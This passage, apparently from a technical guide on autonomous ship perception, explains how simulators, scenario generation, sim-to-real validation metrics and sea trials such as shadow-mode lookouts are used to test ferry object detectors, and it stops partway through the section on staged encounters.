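where *r* is the distance and *α* is the beam's width as an angle. With a 4-degree beam, a single point 1,000 m away becomes an echo 70 m wide, and two small boats side by side 50 m apart merge into one.

The geometry is realistic, but ASVSim leaves out echoes from waves, signals that bounce off several surfaces, and differences between materials. Lesy and colleagues argue that wave echoes matter less on sheltered inland waters. Materials still matter there, though. At the quay in Emden, real radar often measured the distance to a steel wall behind wooden planking, whereas a radar image made from lidar points would show the wood.

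Low-cost radars pose a further problem because they process the signal heavily before the user receives it, and the manufacturer reveals little about how. The student project cannot reproduce the radar's output exactly, so it aims for data that are similar enough for practical purposes.

### Choosing which scenes to run

As with recordings, there are far too many combinations of conditions to cover, so the developer has to choose which scenes to test.

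DNV's generator works backwards from the point where two ships meet. It picks a time, calculates where the ship under test will be, and places the other vessel at or near that point. It then chooses a bearing and speed that fit the desired type of encounter and calculates where the other vessel must start. If the path crosses land or produces the wrong type of encounter, the generator tries again. Pedersen and colleagues recommend testing many variants of each situation because a small change can trigger a failure.

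**Sampling from traffic data.** AIS records show how ships meet in a particular harbour. *Developing robust traffic navigation scenarios for autonomous ship testing*, by Xin, Liu and colleagues, extracts encounters, characterizes them and draws a sample. A sample that matches the operational profile gives a fair picture of ordinary service, but most of its encounters will be harmless. It will also contain no kayaks, swimmers or logs, because they do not transmit AIS signals. For a perception test, the developer has to add these from other sources, such as harbour cameras or interviews with ferry crews.

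**Clustering dangerous conditions.** A developer can collect past accidents, or simulated encounters that would end in a collision if nobody acted, and describe the conditions of each with numbers such as bearing, speed and visibility. A clustering algorithm groups similar cases, and the developer tests a few from each group instead of thousands that are nearly alike. Bolbot et al. (2021) used sampling and clustering to generate encounters for a small short-sea vessel. The groups depend on which conditions the developer records. If the height of the sun is missing from the data, the algorithm will scatter accidents caused by glare among groups unrelated to glare.

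**Searching for failures.** Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, studied an autonomous ferry's collision avoidance system with adaptive stress testing. This method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. Here the program controls the ferry's surroundings, and its score rises as it finds more likely ways to cause a collision. In its usual form, the method works as follows:

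1. The simulator starts an encounter.
2. At each time step *t*, the search program chooses a disturbance *x*ₜ, such as a turn by the other boat or an error in its reported position.
3. The ship's software responds, and the simulator moves both vessels forward.
4. The run ends with a collision or at a time limit, and the program calculates its score.
5. The program adjusts its choices to favour those that led to high scores, and starts again.

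One simple version of the score is

*G* = Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ) − *c* *d*

where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance in service, *d* is the smallest distance between the vessels (zero in a collision), and *c* is a large constant. The last term draws the search towards collisions, and the sum steers it away from far-fetched ones. Suppose one collision requires ten disturbances that each have a probability of one in ten. Its score is −23. Another requires a single one-in-a-thousand disturbance, while everything else is almost certain to happen. Its score is −6.9, so the search prefers it, and it is in fact ten million times more likely.

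A developer searching for perception failures would let the program vary details such as fog, the height of the sun or the colour of a kayak, while a sensor-level simulator draws new images at every step. The search can uncover failures that random sampling would probably miss. But the share of its runs that end in collisions doesn't measure how often collisions would occur in service, because the search is designed to find them. Some failures may also come from faults in the simulator, such as a boat that floats too low in the water, so someone has to check whether each failure could happen at sea.

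### Combining real and simulated data

Bridge simulators, which train ships' officers, already have detailed harbours and realistic traffic. Their pictures convince people but may not be realistic enough for a detector. In *Assessing autonomous ship navigation using bridge simulators enhanced by cycle-consistent adversarial networks*, Brandsæter and Osen (2023) propose translating each picture into a more realistic one, running the detector on the translation, and sending the detections back to the simulator, where an autonomous ship or a human navigator can act on them.

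The translation uses a Cycle-GAN, a set of neural networks trained on a collection of simulated pictures and a collection of real ones, which do not have to show the same scenes. One network turns simulated pictures into realistic ones, and another does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish translated pictures from genuine ones, while the translators learn to produce pictures that these networks cannot distinguish from genuine ones. Training also penalizes any difference between a picture and the version produced by translating it and then translating it back, which helps to preserve the content.

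This penalty does not guarantee that the translation preserves every object. If the translation smooths away a distant kayak, the simulator's labels will still include it, and the test will count a miss against the detector for an object that is not in the image. Small objects are the most likely to disappear, so the developer should compare them before and after translation.

PyGemini can also insert an artificial boat into a real photograph. The software calculates the boat's outline, depth and surface angles from a 3D model, and an image generator paints a boat to match. A developer could use this to add a rare type of boat to a photograph of the ferry's own quay, taken by the ferry's own camera. The label is accurate only if the painted boat fills the outline from the software.

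In mixed-reality testing, a real vessel sails while software simulates the traffic around it. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel tested a market-ready track control system on DLR's research vessel Sally. The simulator received the vessel's position, heading, course and speed, and sent back radar tracks and AIS messages for a simulated ship. The vessel's data reached the simulation after about 0.27 seconds, and its simulated position was typically about a third of a metre from its real one.

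The test was a head-on meeting, in which COLREG requires both vessels to turn clearly to starboard. The system began to turn, went back to its route too early, and then had to avoid the other ship again. The Sally turned through one full circle when the simulated ship held its course, and two when the simulated ship also tried to avoid a collision. With a real ship ahead, the crew would probably have had to stop the test before they saw this behaviour.

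The campaign used the real vessel's steering and propulsion, but its traffic was still object-level. The system received finished radar tracks, so the campaign did not test detection. Bathmann and Hahn, also using the Sally, simulated sensor data instead. As the vessel passed through the lock at Emden, their software used its live position to simulate two lidars on the shore five times a second. An assistance system used the resulting points to display distances to the sides of the lock. The trial showed that simulated sensor data could keep pace with a moving vessel, but Bathmann and Hahn report no comparison with a real lidar at the same place.

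For a camera, the software would have to draw the simulated boat into live video, with the right lighting, waves and objects in front of it. Piotrowski and colleagues cite work on military ground vehicles that added virtual objects to camera and lidar data, so the approach is possible in principle.

### Good training data can still make a poor test

Simulated training data can greatly improve a detector's performance on real recordings. Li and colleagues trained a lidar detector on real recordings from SeePerSea, a public maritime dataset, and tested it on other real recordings from it. Training the detector on simulated data first raised its average precision (AP) from 7.41 to 38.10 when they used a tenth of the real training data, and from 55.13 to 76.60 when they used all of it.

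For cameras, the benefit was less consistent. Li and colleagues compared detectors trained first on simulated ships with detectors trained first on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The detectors trained first on simulated ships did as well or better on two real datasets at an IoU threshold of 0.5. On a third dataset, SeaShips, the detector trained first on COCO scored 84.4 and the one trained first on simulated ships scored 72.4 when both used only 1% of the real training images.

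These gains do not show that a detector scores the same in the simulator as at sea. Simulated water with too little glare can still help a detector learn the shape of a hull, and later training on real images can correct the simulation's errors. But in a test on the same water, the detector would raise fewer false alarms than it would at sea, and no later step would correct the result.

Raza and colleagues' experiment shows how much the two uses can differ. They trained one detector on real images and another on real and simulated images together, then tested both detectors on each kind of image.

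| Training images | mAP on simulated test images | mAP on real test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.281 | 0.614 |
| Real and simulated | 0.873 | 0.618 |

The simulated images more than tripled the score on the simulated test but barely changed it on the real one. On real images, recall rose from 0.561 to 0.577 while precision fell from 0.698 to 0.674. Data leakage probably inflated the simulated score, because Raza and colleagues divided the images at random even though they came from video and many had weather effects added afterwards.

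A high score on simulated images is more encouraging if the detector has never trained on them, but it can also mislead. Lesy and colleagues ran a network trained only on real images on one simulated voyage in ASVSim. Its overlap with the correct labels was 0.99 for water and 0.94 for obstacles, and they suggest that the simulator could be used for preliminary validation. But the obstacle class included everything other than water and sky, such as buildings on the shore. If obstacles fill a quarter of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, a kayak of 9 by 15 pixels makes up less than 0.03% of the obstacle pixels, and the network could miss it with no visible change in the score.

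## Checking the simulator and where it misleads

A simulator can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If the simulated water has too little glare, the detector finds boats that it would miss at sea, which gives the developer false confidence. A simulated night that is too dark makes the detector miss boats it would find at sea, and the developer spends weeks on a fault that doesn't exist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies on self-driving cars, describes both errors.

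Validating a simulator means showing that it is accurate enough for one stated use. A simulator may be accurate enough for choosing between two detectors but not for estimating how many kayaks either will miss. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor-data accuracy together with vehicle behaviour. A study that measures only how closely simulated images match real ones cannot show whether the test results also match.

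### Running one detector on two versions of a scene

The most direct check is to rebuild a real recorded scene in the simulator, with the same boats, positions, light and camera, and run the same detector on both versions at the same threshold. Any difference in the results then comes from the rebuilt scene or its labels.

Comparing only the mean scores can hide differences between simulated and real results. Suppose a detector scores 0.6 on every real image, but in the simulator it scores 0.9 on half the images and 0.3 on the other half. The means are equal, yet the simulator has produced failures that do not occur in reality. Comparing the two distributions would reveal this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, computes the share of images that score at or below each value and finds the largest difference in that share between the real and simulated sets. Here the difference is 0.5,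 because half the simulated images and none of the real ones score 0.3 or less.

The detector can produce identical score distributions on real and simulated images while failing on different objects. For example, it may find one kayak and miss another in reality, and do the reverse in the simulator. The developer therefore also has to go through the matched images and count how often the detector failed on the same object in both.

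The usual statistical tests are designed to detect a difference between real and simulated results, but the developer wants to show that there isn't a large one. Suppose the detector finds 172 of 200 real boats (86%) and 1,800 of 2,000 simulated boats (90%). The 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 9 percentage points. The difference would not be significant in a standard test, although the simulator may be overstating recall by 9 points. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, perhaps 3 points, and require the whole interval to be within that limit. In this example, the developer would need many more real boats.

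### Fifty-two rebuilt harbour images

Sharma, Carrillo-Perez and Barnes tried this with ships in *Comparing Photorealism in Game Engines for Synthetic Maritime Computer Vision Datasets*. They used ShipSG, a set of 3,505 photographs taken from a rooftop above a port basin in Bremerhaven, with 11,625 ships outlined by hand. A detector trained on 80% of the photographs had a mean average precision (mAP) of 76.5% on the remaining 701.

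The researchers chose 52 of the 701 images and rebuilt them in two game engines, Unity and Unreal. The images varied in ship type, time of day and light, and some were foggy. The researchers made a scale model of the port using measurements from Google Maps, and resized 21 commercial ship models to match the real vessels. In a master's thesis of the same title, Sharma (2024) describes how to work out the real camera's orientation from the vanishing point in a photograph. Both engines used the same panoramic pictures of the sky so that differences in the clouds would not affect the comparison.

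The team then removed one effect at a time. The table shows the detector's mAP in percent, without any retraining.

| Version of the rebuilt images | Unreal, labelled by hand | Unity, labelled by hand | Unity, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects | 71.7 | 72.3 | 62.7 |
| No direct sunlight | 71.5 | 69.3 | 62.0 |
| No water | 71.5 | 69.3 | 62.7 |
| Flat surface instead of water | 72.0 | 69.6 | 62.2 |
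| No lens distortion | 71.3 | 72.3 | 63.7 |
| Black and white | 71.0 | 69.6 | 62.3 |

The best result, 72.3%, is 4.2 points below the score on real photographs, but the gap on the rebuilt images alone was probably much larger. According to their description, Sharma and colleagues replaced 52 photographs in the validation set with the rebuilt images and left the other 649 unchanged, so only 7% of the set differed. If mAP were a simple average over images, the rebuilt ones would have scored about 57 points lower than the photographs they replaced.

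That figure is not a usable estimate, because the same calculation for the automatic labels gives an impossible drop of 186 points on a 100-point scale. One possible explanation is that mAP gives every ship class equal weight, so the 52 images would have a disproportionate effect on the score if they contained most of the examples of a rare class. Alternatively, the scoring may have differed from the published description. The true size of the gap is unknown because the paper gives no score for the 52 images by themselves, either as photographs or as rebuilt scenes. Scoring those two groups separately would measure it.

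The automatic labels lowered the score by almost ten points even though the pictures were the same. The people who labelled ShipSG had outlined only what they could see. Unity's labelling tool outlined the entire hull, including the part under water, so a detector that traced the visible ship perfectly would still have lost points.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that more realistic images consistently score better. The hand-labelled Unity images support this for sunlight, water and colour, but the Unreal images do not. All six Unreal versions scored within one point of each other, and a flat surface did slightly better than simulated water. Mixing in so many real photographs may have hidden larger differences. The thesis also notes that, without direct sunlight, the detector labelled the bridge of a cargo ship as a tug. That single error is perhaps more useful to a developer than the averages.

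### Darkness and rain at a road junction

The DLR team reported no separate scores for fog or low light. A road-traffic study from the Dutch research organization TNO is more informative about darkness and rain. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues filmed a junction in Eindhoven in four conditions and rebuilt it in Unity. Their detectors, like DLR's, were from the YOLOv8 family. The junction had many of the problems of a harbour at night, including bright lamps, reflections from a wet surface and small, distant objects. A harbour also has moving water, which is harder to simulate than asphalt.

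The researchers labelled 60 real frames in each condition and generated 1,000 simulated ones, with vehicles placed at random along the lanes. They tested a small and a large detector, both trained only on everyday photographs. The table gives the average precision (AP). A box needed an IoU of just 0.25 to count as correct.

| Condition | Real, small detector | Real, large detector | Simulated, small detector | Simulated, large detector |
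|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

The simulator exaggerated the effect of darkness on the small detector, whose AP fell from 0.55 to 0.36 in simulation but only from 0.67 to 0.64 in reality. The order of the conditions was also wrong, since both detectors did worst on a dry night in the simulator but in rain at night on the real footage. A developer who used the simulator to decide which conditions to record first would have chosen dry nights over rainy ones.

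The large detector's scores on rainy nights, 0.61 in reality and 0.59 in the simulator, are the closest match in the table but also the most misleading. On dry nights, its simulated score was 0.20 too low. The simulated darkness was too difficult and the simulated rain had almost no effect, and for this detector the two errors happened to cancel out. The simulator would have passed if the team had validated it only on rainy nights.

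Sixty frames from one 15-minute video is a small sample, so unusual traffic could account for part of the difference. The simulator also had a higher proportion of trucks than the real junction, one for every eight cars, and the detectors often missed the simulated trucks or labelled them as cars. Scoring only cars brought the results closer together, but most still differed significantly.

Fokkinga and colleagues repeated the comparison on five drives from KITTI, a public collection of road recordings that has a frame-by-frame virtual copy. On a drive through a busy junction, the large detector's mean AP was 0.50 in both versions, but it produced 1,099 false alarms on the real frames and 524 on the copy. On a forest road, the counts were 1,022 and 267.

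Many of these false alarms were real, partly hidden cars that nobody had labelled in the real recordings. On the forest road, both versions had 1,413 labelled vehicles, but the copy left out some cars that are visible in the real images. Real streets also contain more objects that can confuse a detector. The pattern reversed for the large detector at the Eindhoven junction at night, when false alarms made up a larger share of its detections in the simulator.

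### Comparing tracks instead of boxes

A difference in detection scores does not always affect the ship, since a tracker can keep following an object that the detector misses for a few frames. *Hellinger Metrics for Validating High Fidelity Simulators Using Target Tracking* (2023), by the Norwegian team behind the Autoferry Gemini simulator, therefore proposes comparing tracker outputs. The team ran the same tracker on real and synthetic lidar data and measured how much its outputs differed.

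For each possible boat, this type of tracker gives a probability that the boat exists and a probability distribution for its position and motion. The Hellinger distance between two distributions *p* and *q* is

*H* = √(1 − ∫ √(*p*(*x*) *q*(*x*)) d*x*)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. For a single possible boat, the existence probabilities enter as well:

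*H*² = 1 − √((1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)) − *B* √(*r*₁*r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the existence probabilities from the real and synthetic data, and *B* is the overlap between the two position distributions, given by the integral in the first formula. If both distributions are bell curves with standard deviation *σ* and their centres are a distance *d* apart, then *B* = e^(−*d*²/8*σ*²).

Suppose the tracker, using real lidar data, gives a boat a 90% chance of existing and places it 50 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 1 m. With synthetic data, it gives the same probability but places the boat at 51 m. The Hellinger distance between the two estimates is 0.33. If the tracker instead places the boat at 50 m with synthetic data but gives it only a 50% chance of existing, the distance is again 0.33. The difference in position would hardly matter to a ferry, but the difference in probability could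 lead the software to ignore the boat. A developer therefore has to look at the position and existence terms separately.

The measure also depends on the tracker's reported uncertainty. A 3 m offset gives a distance of 0.78 when the standard deviation is 1 m, but 0.33 when it is 3 m. This is reasonable, because an offset matters more when the tracker reports a precise position, but it also means that a small, constant bias can produce a high value. With several boats, the usual version of the measure does not account for which track belongs to which boat, so it does not detect when two identities are swapped.

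A crude sensor model can look realistic if only the tracker's output is compared. In *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021) recorded a car driving a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar and reproduced the drive with three radar models. The simplest model detected every object within range and made no measurement errors. Another followed the paths of radio waves and included noise. Judged by the tracker's output, the simplest model was the most realistic. The tracker's settings suited the real radar, so it followed the car closely with real data, as it did with error-free data. The more elaborate model put most radar points on the visible edge of the car, which shifted the whole track.

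Ngo and colleagues therefore compare the raw radar points as well, by number, distance, direction and speed. They average the results from all levels into one overall gap, but the separate results are more useful for a ship. A radar model without false echoes could produce accurate tracks of a single boat in open water and still be unsuitable for testing in a crowded harbour.

A detector can also reach the same output in the simulator and in reality from different evidence. Wang and colleagues found that some ship detectors rely more on the wake than the hull. If the simulator draws unusually clear wakes, such a detector might find a boat by its wake in the simulator and by its hull in reality. The scores would match while the boat was moving, but not once it stopped and left no wake.

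*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this problem. The software alters an image's pixels step by step, as little as possible, until the network's output shifts by a set amount. The altered pixels form a map of the evidence the output depended on. The software makes one map for the real image and one for its simulated twin, divides both into a coarse grid, and calculates the mean squared difference between the cells. A second version groups the pixels by what they show, such as road or sky, so that a developer can see what the network relied on too much.

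Safaei and colleagues compared ten image generators using three driving networks. When images looked more alike or led to more similar outputs, the evidence the networks used was at best weakly and inconsistently more alike. In a control experiment, comparing maps of this evidence revealed a deliberately planted difference that comparing outputs did not. However, the maps are noisy and depend on the settings. The three networks steered or marked out lanes and drivable road, but none drew boxes around objects, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with a ship detector.

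### Finding the cause of a difference

Once a developer knows that the two versions differ, they need to find out why. The causes overlap, but each has a test that helps separate it from the others.

**Missing clutter.** Simulated harbours tend to have too little clutter. Sharma and colleagues left out the background land and buildings because most of the ships were closer to the camera, which also removed things a detector could mistake for ships. Wakes cause clutter for radar, camera and lidar, according to *Simulation of maritime radar in a harbour environment*, and a realistic radar model also has to include the shadow that one vessel casts on another. To test for missing clutter, the developer can run the detector on real and simulated scenes without boats and compare the false alarms per hour. Nobody has to draw bounding boxes for this test, but someone does have to confirm that the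 real scenes contained no boats.

**Wrong light or water.** *Enhancing Maritime Object Detection in Real-Time with RT-DETR and Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a ship detector trained partly on synthetic images. It sometimes raised false alarms near the horizon, which the paper links to differences between synthetic and real images. To find such a difference, the developer can change one condition in the synthetic images and keep the rest fixed. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this use of synthetic data a probe. Validation also requires real images of the same change, such as the same moored boats filmed from the same spot at noon and after dark. If the simulator is accurate, the detector's score should change by about the same amount in both versions. At the Eindhoven junction, the small detector's score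 fell by 0.03 after dark in reality and by 0.19 in the simulator, which suggests a problem with the simulated lighting.

**Idealized sensors.** Copying the figures from a sensor's datasheet is not enough to reproduce the sensor. Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations*, parked a car with a 128-beam lidar and recorded a pedestrian and a vehicle moving straight away from it. They reproduced the test in CARLA, a driving simulator, and counted the laser points on the target in each one-metre band of distance. Their similarity score is

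DSS = max(0, 1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ| / *r*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the average numbers of simulated and real points in band *i*, and *N* is the number of bands in which the real lidar recorded any points. If the real lidar returns 100 points in one band and 10 in another, and the simulated one returns 150 and 5, both bands are off by half and the score is 0.5.

With the beam count and viewing angle from the datasheet, the score was 0.267 for the vehicle and 0.213 for the pedestrian. The simulator had spaced the 128 beams evenly, but the real lidar concentrates 104 of them in a narrow band around the horizontal. With the true beam angles, the scores rose to 0.709 and 0.559. The researchers analysed only one run for each combination and do not specify what score is high enough.

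An average over all distances can also hide poor performance at some of them. A third version simulated only the narrow central band, with evenly spaced beams. It scored 0.558 for the pedestrian, almost the same as the version with the true angles, even though it did poorly at close range. A ferry depends on close-range lidar when it comes alongside a quay, so its developer should check each distance range separately. The same test is easy to run on the water, with a small boat sailing straight away from the moored ferry.

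Simulating other sensor errors requires measurements of the actual device. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes a virtual copy of a commercial lidar, with settings such as the short dead time after each detected pulse taken from real recordings. One aim is to correct for range walk, an error in measured distance that varies with the strength of the reflection. A white hull and a dark rubber fender at the same distance could then produce slightly different readings, as they might with a real lidar.

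**Label mismatch.** In both the DLR and TNO studies, part of the apparent gap came from differences in labelling rather than in how the images looked. The remedy is to have people label a sample of the simulated images by the rules they used for the real ones, then score the detector again. Any change in the score comes from the labels. Sharma and colleagues in effect did this when they replaced Unity's outlines with their own, and the mAP rose from 62.7% to 72.3%. Fokkinga and colleagues tried a shortcut on the KITTI copies, removing every automatic box less than 15 pixels wide or high, but the mismatch remained because many of the disputed cars were large enough but mostly hidden.

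A simulator contains only what its developers thought to include. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that some real variation may be impossible to predict, in which case nobody can completely close the gap between simulation and reality. No test can list the missing scenarios, but a developer can estimate how often they occur. Each time the ship records a batch of new encounters, someone checks whether the simulator's scene generator could have produced them. If 10 of the latest 200 had no counterpart, perhaps because a rowing club had started towing its boats in a line, the simulated tests do not cover about 5% of encounters. This estimate does not predict what the next missing scenario will be, and 200 encounters are too few to reveal rare ones.

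### The validation dilemma

All of these tests need real recordings, but developers usually turn to simulation because real recordings of the conditions they want to test, such as kayaks in fog, are scarce. With enough of these recordings, a developer could test the detector on them directly and wouldn't need the simulator. Fokkinga and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that nobody has yet found a way to validate simulated test data without real data.

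One reply is that validating a simulator takes far less real data than testing perception does. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports more than 10,000 simulated scenarios for a car and a small number of tests with a physical vehicle. The physical tests helped calibrate the simulator and also showed the drop in perception that the simulations had predicted. This is encouraging, but agreement that conditions make perception worse is much weaker evidence than agreement about how much worse. And if the same tests are used to adjust a simulator and to check it, good agreement is partly a result of the adjustment. A developer with 20 real encounters in fog could use ten to adjust the simulated fog and the other ten to check it.

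Correcting the simulator's results in difficult conditions by the error measured in easy ones can leave a large error, as the TNO figures show. On a dry day, the small detector's simulated AP was 0.12 too low. Adding 0.12 to its simulated score for a dry night gives 0.48, which is still 0.16 below the real score of 0.64. The result at Eindhoven was too pessimistic, which is safer than too optimistic, but simulated results for fog on water could be too optimistic.

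The real images don't have to show the same scenes as the simulated ones, which makes them cheaper to collect. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, tested a method for this with traffic cones and a scaled-down vehicle:

1. For each labelled cone, the software cuts out a patch of the label map around it, which shows the cone's size and any neighbouring cones.
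2. It searches both the real and the simulated set for cones with similar patches, using the overlap between the labels as the measure of similarity.
3. It collects the detector's IoU for each of these cones and compares the two groups.
4. It repeats this for every cone and averages the results.

The comparison in the third step uses the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values would have to move to turn into the other. Suppose the detector misses one of four real cones, giving IoUs of 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but finds all four simulated cones, with IoUs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Only one value has to move, by 0.6, so the distance is 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15.

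A developer can also use the method to compare real images with other real images. This shows how much the results vary without any simulator and gives a baseline for judging simulated images. The same approach would give a sensible pass mark for the Hellinger distance. The software also lists objects that have no counterpart in the other set. If the real images show a kayak in front of a crowded quay and the simulated set has nothing like it, the developer learns that the comparison didn't cover that case.

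But Elmquist and colleagues' method still needs labelled real images, and its patches describe the layout of a scene but not its light or weather, so a kayak in fog and one in sunshine could count as equivalent. A ship developer would have to divide the images by condition first, and would again have too few foggy ones.

Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for checks that require no labels. A detector is usually less confident about distant vehicles, so they plotted its confidence against the position of each box in the image, which indicates distance for a fixed camera. A simulator that reproduced reality should produce a similar curve to the real images. Most of the curves differed significantly, and for several scenes no simple curve fitted the data well. They also noticed that the camera in the KITTI copy appeared to be tilted slightly further upwards than the real one. A check like this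 can expose a crude mistake with little effort, but it cannot establish that the simulator is right, because the confidence scores could match even if the detector missed different objects in the simulated and real images.

The replies reduce how much real data a developer needs for rare conditions, but none of them removes the dilemma for conditions that nobody has recorded.

### Inferences that survive an imperfect simulator

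Some conclusions do not depend on how realistic the images are. The track control system that sent the research vessel Sally round in a full circle received only finished tracks, so the simulated ship's appearance had no bearing on the fault. Nor does image realism matter when software crashes because a sensor drops out, or confuses port and starboard when converting coordinates. Conclusions about geometry are fairly safe too. If a simulator with accurate dimensions shows that the ferry's own mast hides a strip of water from the camera, the real mast will also hide it.

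Conditional results are also reliable. Løvoll and colleagues measured how position errors affect the passing distance without using rendered images. Their simulator could support a statement such as "if the module loses this boat for five seconds, the ferry passes 20 m closer", provided that it models the ship's motion and the other traffic accurately. Real recordings are needed to measure how often the module loses a boat for five seconds.

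A simulator may also rank detectors correctly when it gets their scores wrong. In the TNO study, the large detector beat the small one on all five drives and in all four conditions at the junction, in both the real and the simulated versions. But the detectors differed so much in size that this result was easy to predict. The simulator ranked the weather conditions at the same junction incorrectly, so a developer cannot assume that every comparison is reliable. Two detectors with nearly equal scores would need a test on real images.

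Failures found in simulation are useful because they give the developer specific problems to check, which passes do not. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite evidence that only some of these failures recur on the physical vehicle. The developer can check each one by staging the scene or searching old recordings for something similar. If the detector misses a grey kayak against a grey quay in the simulator, an afternoon of testing with a borrowed kayak will show whether the problem is real.

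A simulator is least reliable for the results a developer most wants from it: absolute recall, the density of fog in which the ship may still sail, and the rate of missed encounters. Suppose the module misses 50 of a million simulated encounters, or one in 20,000. That is half the limit of one in 10,000 for the ferry in the earlier example. But if the simulator leaves out a hazard, such as spray drying to salt on the lens, that causes a miss in one of every 5,000 real encounters, the true rate is about one in 4,000, or two and a half times the limit. Simulating another million encounters would make the estimate of one in 20,000 more precise but would not correct the error, because the hazard would still be missing.

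## Trials at sea and how much they can prove

Sea trials expose the module to dried salt, unusual craft and shifting light, whether or not anyone has simulated them. But a trial can reveal a missed boat only if somebody knows the boat was there, and how they know depends on the form of the trial.

| Form of trial | Source of ground truth | Misses that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording during crewed voyages | Radar, AIS and people who review the video later | Objects that no other sensor recorded and no reviewer spotted |
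| Running the module silently beside a human lookout | The lookout's observations, radar and AIS | Objects that the lookout, the other sensors and the module all missed |
| Staged encounters | Satellite positioning receivers on the test boats | Passing boats with no receiver or AIS |
| Supervised operation | The supervisor's interventions, near misses and system logs | Misses without consequences, for example because the other boat gave way |

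### Recording first and scoring later

Recording sensor data is the cheapest form of sea trial, because the ship sails anyway and its crew keeps the lookout. ESA's *Baltic ferry gathers data for self aware sailing* describes a team that recorded data on ferry trips in August and October and planned more days for December. The team used the recordings to train and test its sensor-fusion software, and planned a later sea test to verify its performance.

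Raw recordings have to be scored before they can show whether a perception system missed any boats. Ramesh and Pollachi Malaiyalaswamy (2025), in *Data-driven Development Framework for ADAS and Automation for Marine Applications*, fitted a test vessel of the engine maker Volvo Penta with lidar, cameras and a high-bandwidth logger. They defined measures for missed obstacles, false detections and the consistency of tracking, and they logged data on the water. They did not calculate the measures and left ground truth to future work, so the campaign produced no perception results.

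### Beside a human lookout

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the module processes live or recorded images while a human navigates, and its output has no effect on the ship. Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic Outlook*, compared a detector with navigators on Danish ferries in this way. In the summer of 2018, the navigators wore eye-tracking glasses while cameras recorded the view ahead. The researchers later ran the detector on the images and compared when it first detected each object with when the navigator first fixed their gaze on it, defined as looking at it for at least a tenth of a second.

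The detector picked up objects an average of 24 seconds before the navigator looked at them, with a lead of 30 seconds for ships and 11 seconds for buoys. The lead varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If the differences follow the bell curve the researchers fitted, the navigator looked first in about 28% of cases.

The navigator may also have known about a ship before looking at it. The glasses could not show which symbols a navigator was reading on the radar or chart screens, because the symbols were too small and the screens too dim against the daylight outside. On the crossing from Elsinore to Helsingborg, one navigator watched a headland because large, fast ships sometimes appeared from behind it. A comparison of first sightings does not measure that kind of anticipation.

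The timing comparison includes only objects that both the navigator and the detector observed. Blanke and colleagues also tested the detector on 111 labelled images from the ferries' cameras. It found all 130 nearby ships and buoys, but only about a third of the distant buoys and two thirds of the distant ships. It also made 40 false detections of ships and buoys, many of them caused by clouds or distant land. A person judged by eye which objects counted as near, so these results do not give a detection range in metres. The eye-tracking worked only in daylight, so the timing comparison does not cover night-time.

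In a more recent trial, the classification society Lloyd's Register assessed Orca AI's camera system on a container ship in the Mediterranean, according to Workboat365's *LR and Orca AI advance validation of AI-enabled navigation systems*. The trial covered 828 nautical miles over five days, including night operations and the busy Strait of Messina. The 98 observations, about half an hour apart in open water and five minutes apart in heavy traffic, covered 739 relevant targets.

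Workboat365 reports a precision of 94%, a recall of 98.6% and 635 correct detections "out of the 739 targets". The recall does not match the counts. With 635 correct detections, a recall of 98.6% means the system missed 9 objects. But if all 739 targets were real objects, it missed 104, and its recall was 86%. Some targets may have been left out of the calculation for a good reason, but the article does not explain the difference.

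Another problem is that the ground truth came partly from the Orca AI system's own screen and recordings, along with radar, AIS and visual observations. It could therefore include objects that only the system detected, but it included objects the system missed only if another source recorded them. An unlit boat with no AIS and a faint radar echo would be left out if the cameras also missed it, so recall measured this way is likely to be too high.

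A developer can estimate how many objects both the lookout and the module missed with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the lookout records 80 objects, the module detects 90, and 72 appear on both lists. The module found 72 of the lookout's 80 objects, or 90%. If it found the same share of all objects, its 90 detections imply a total of 100. The two lists together contain 98, so both missed about two.

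This calculation assumes that the lookout and the module miss objects independently. A grey kayak in low sun is hard for both to spot, so the true number of shared misses is probably higher than calculated. The lookout also has to keep a separate list without seeing the module's display, but in the Orca AI trial the display stood in the middle of the bridge console.

### Staged encounters with known boats

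Staged trials provide ground truth for a few boats. Each test boat carries a satellite positioning receiver, so testers can tell when the perception system missed a boat, even if nobody on the ferry saw it.

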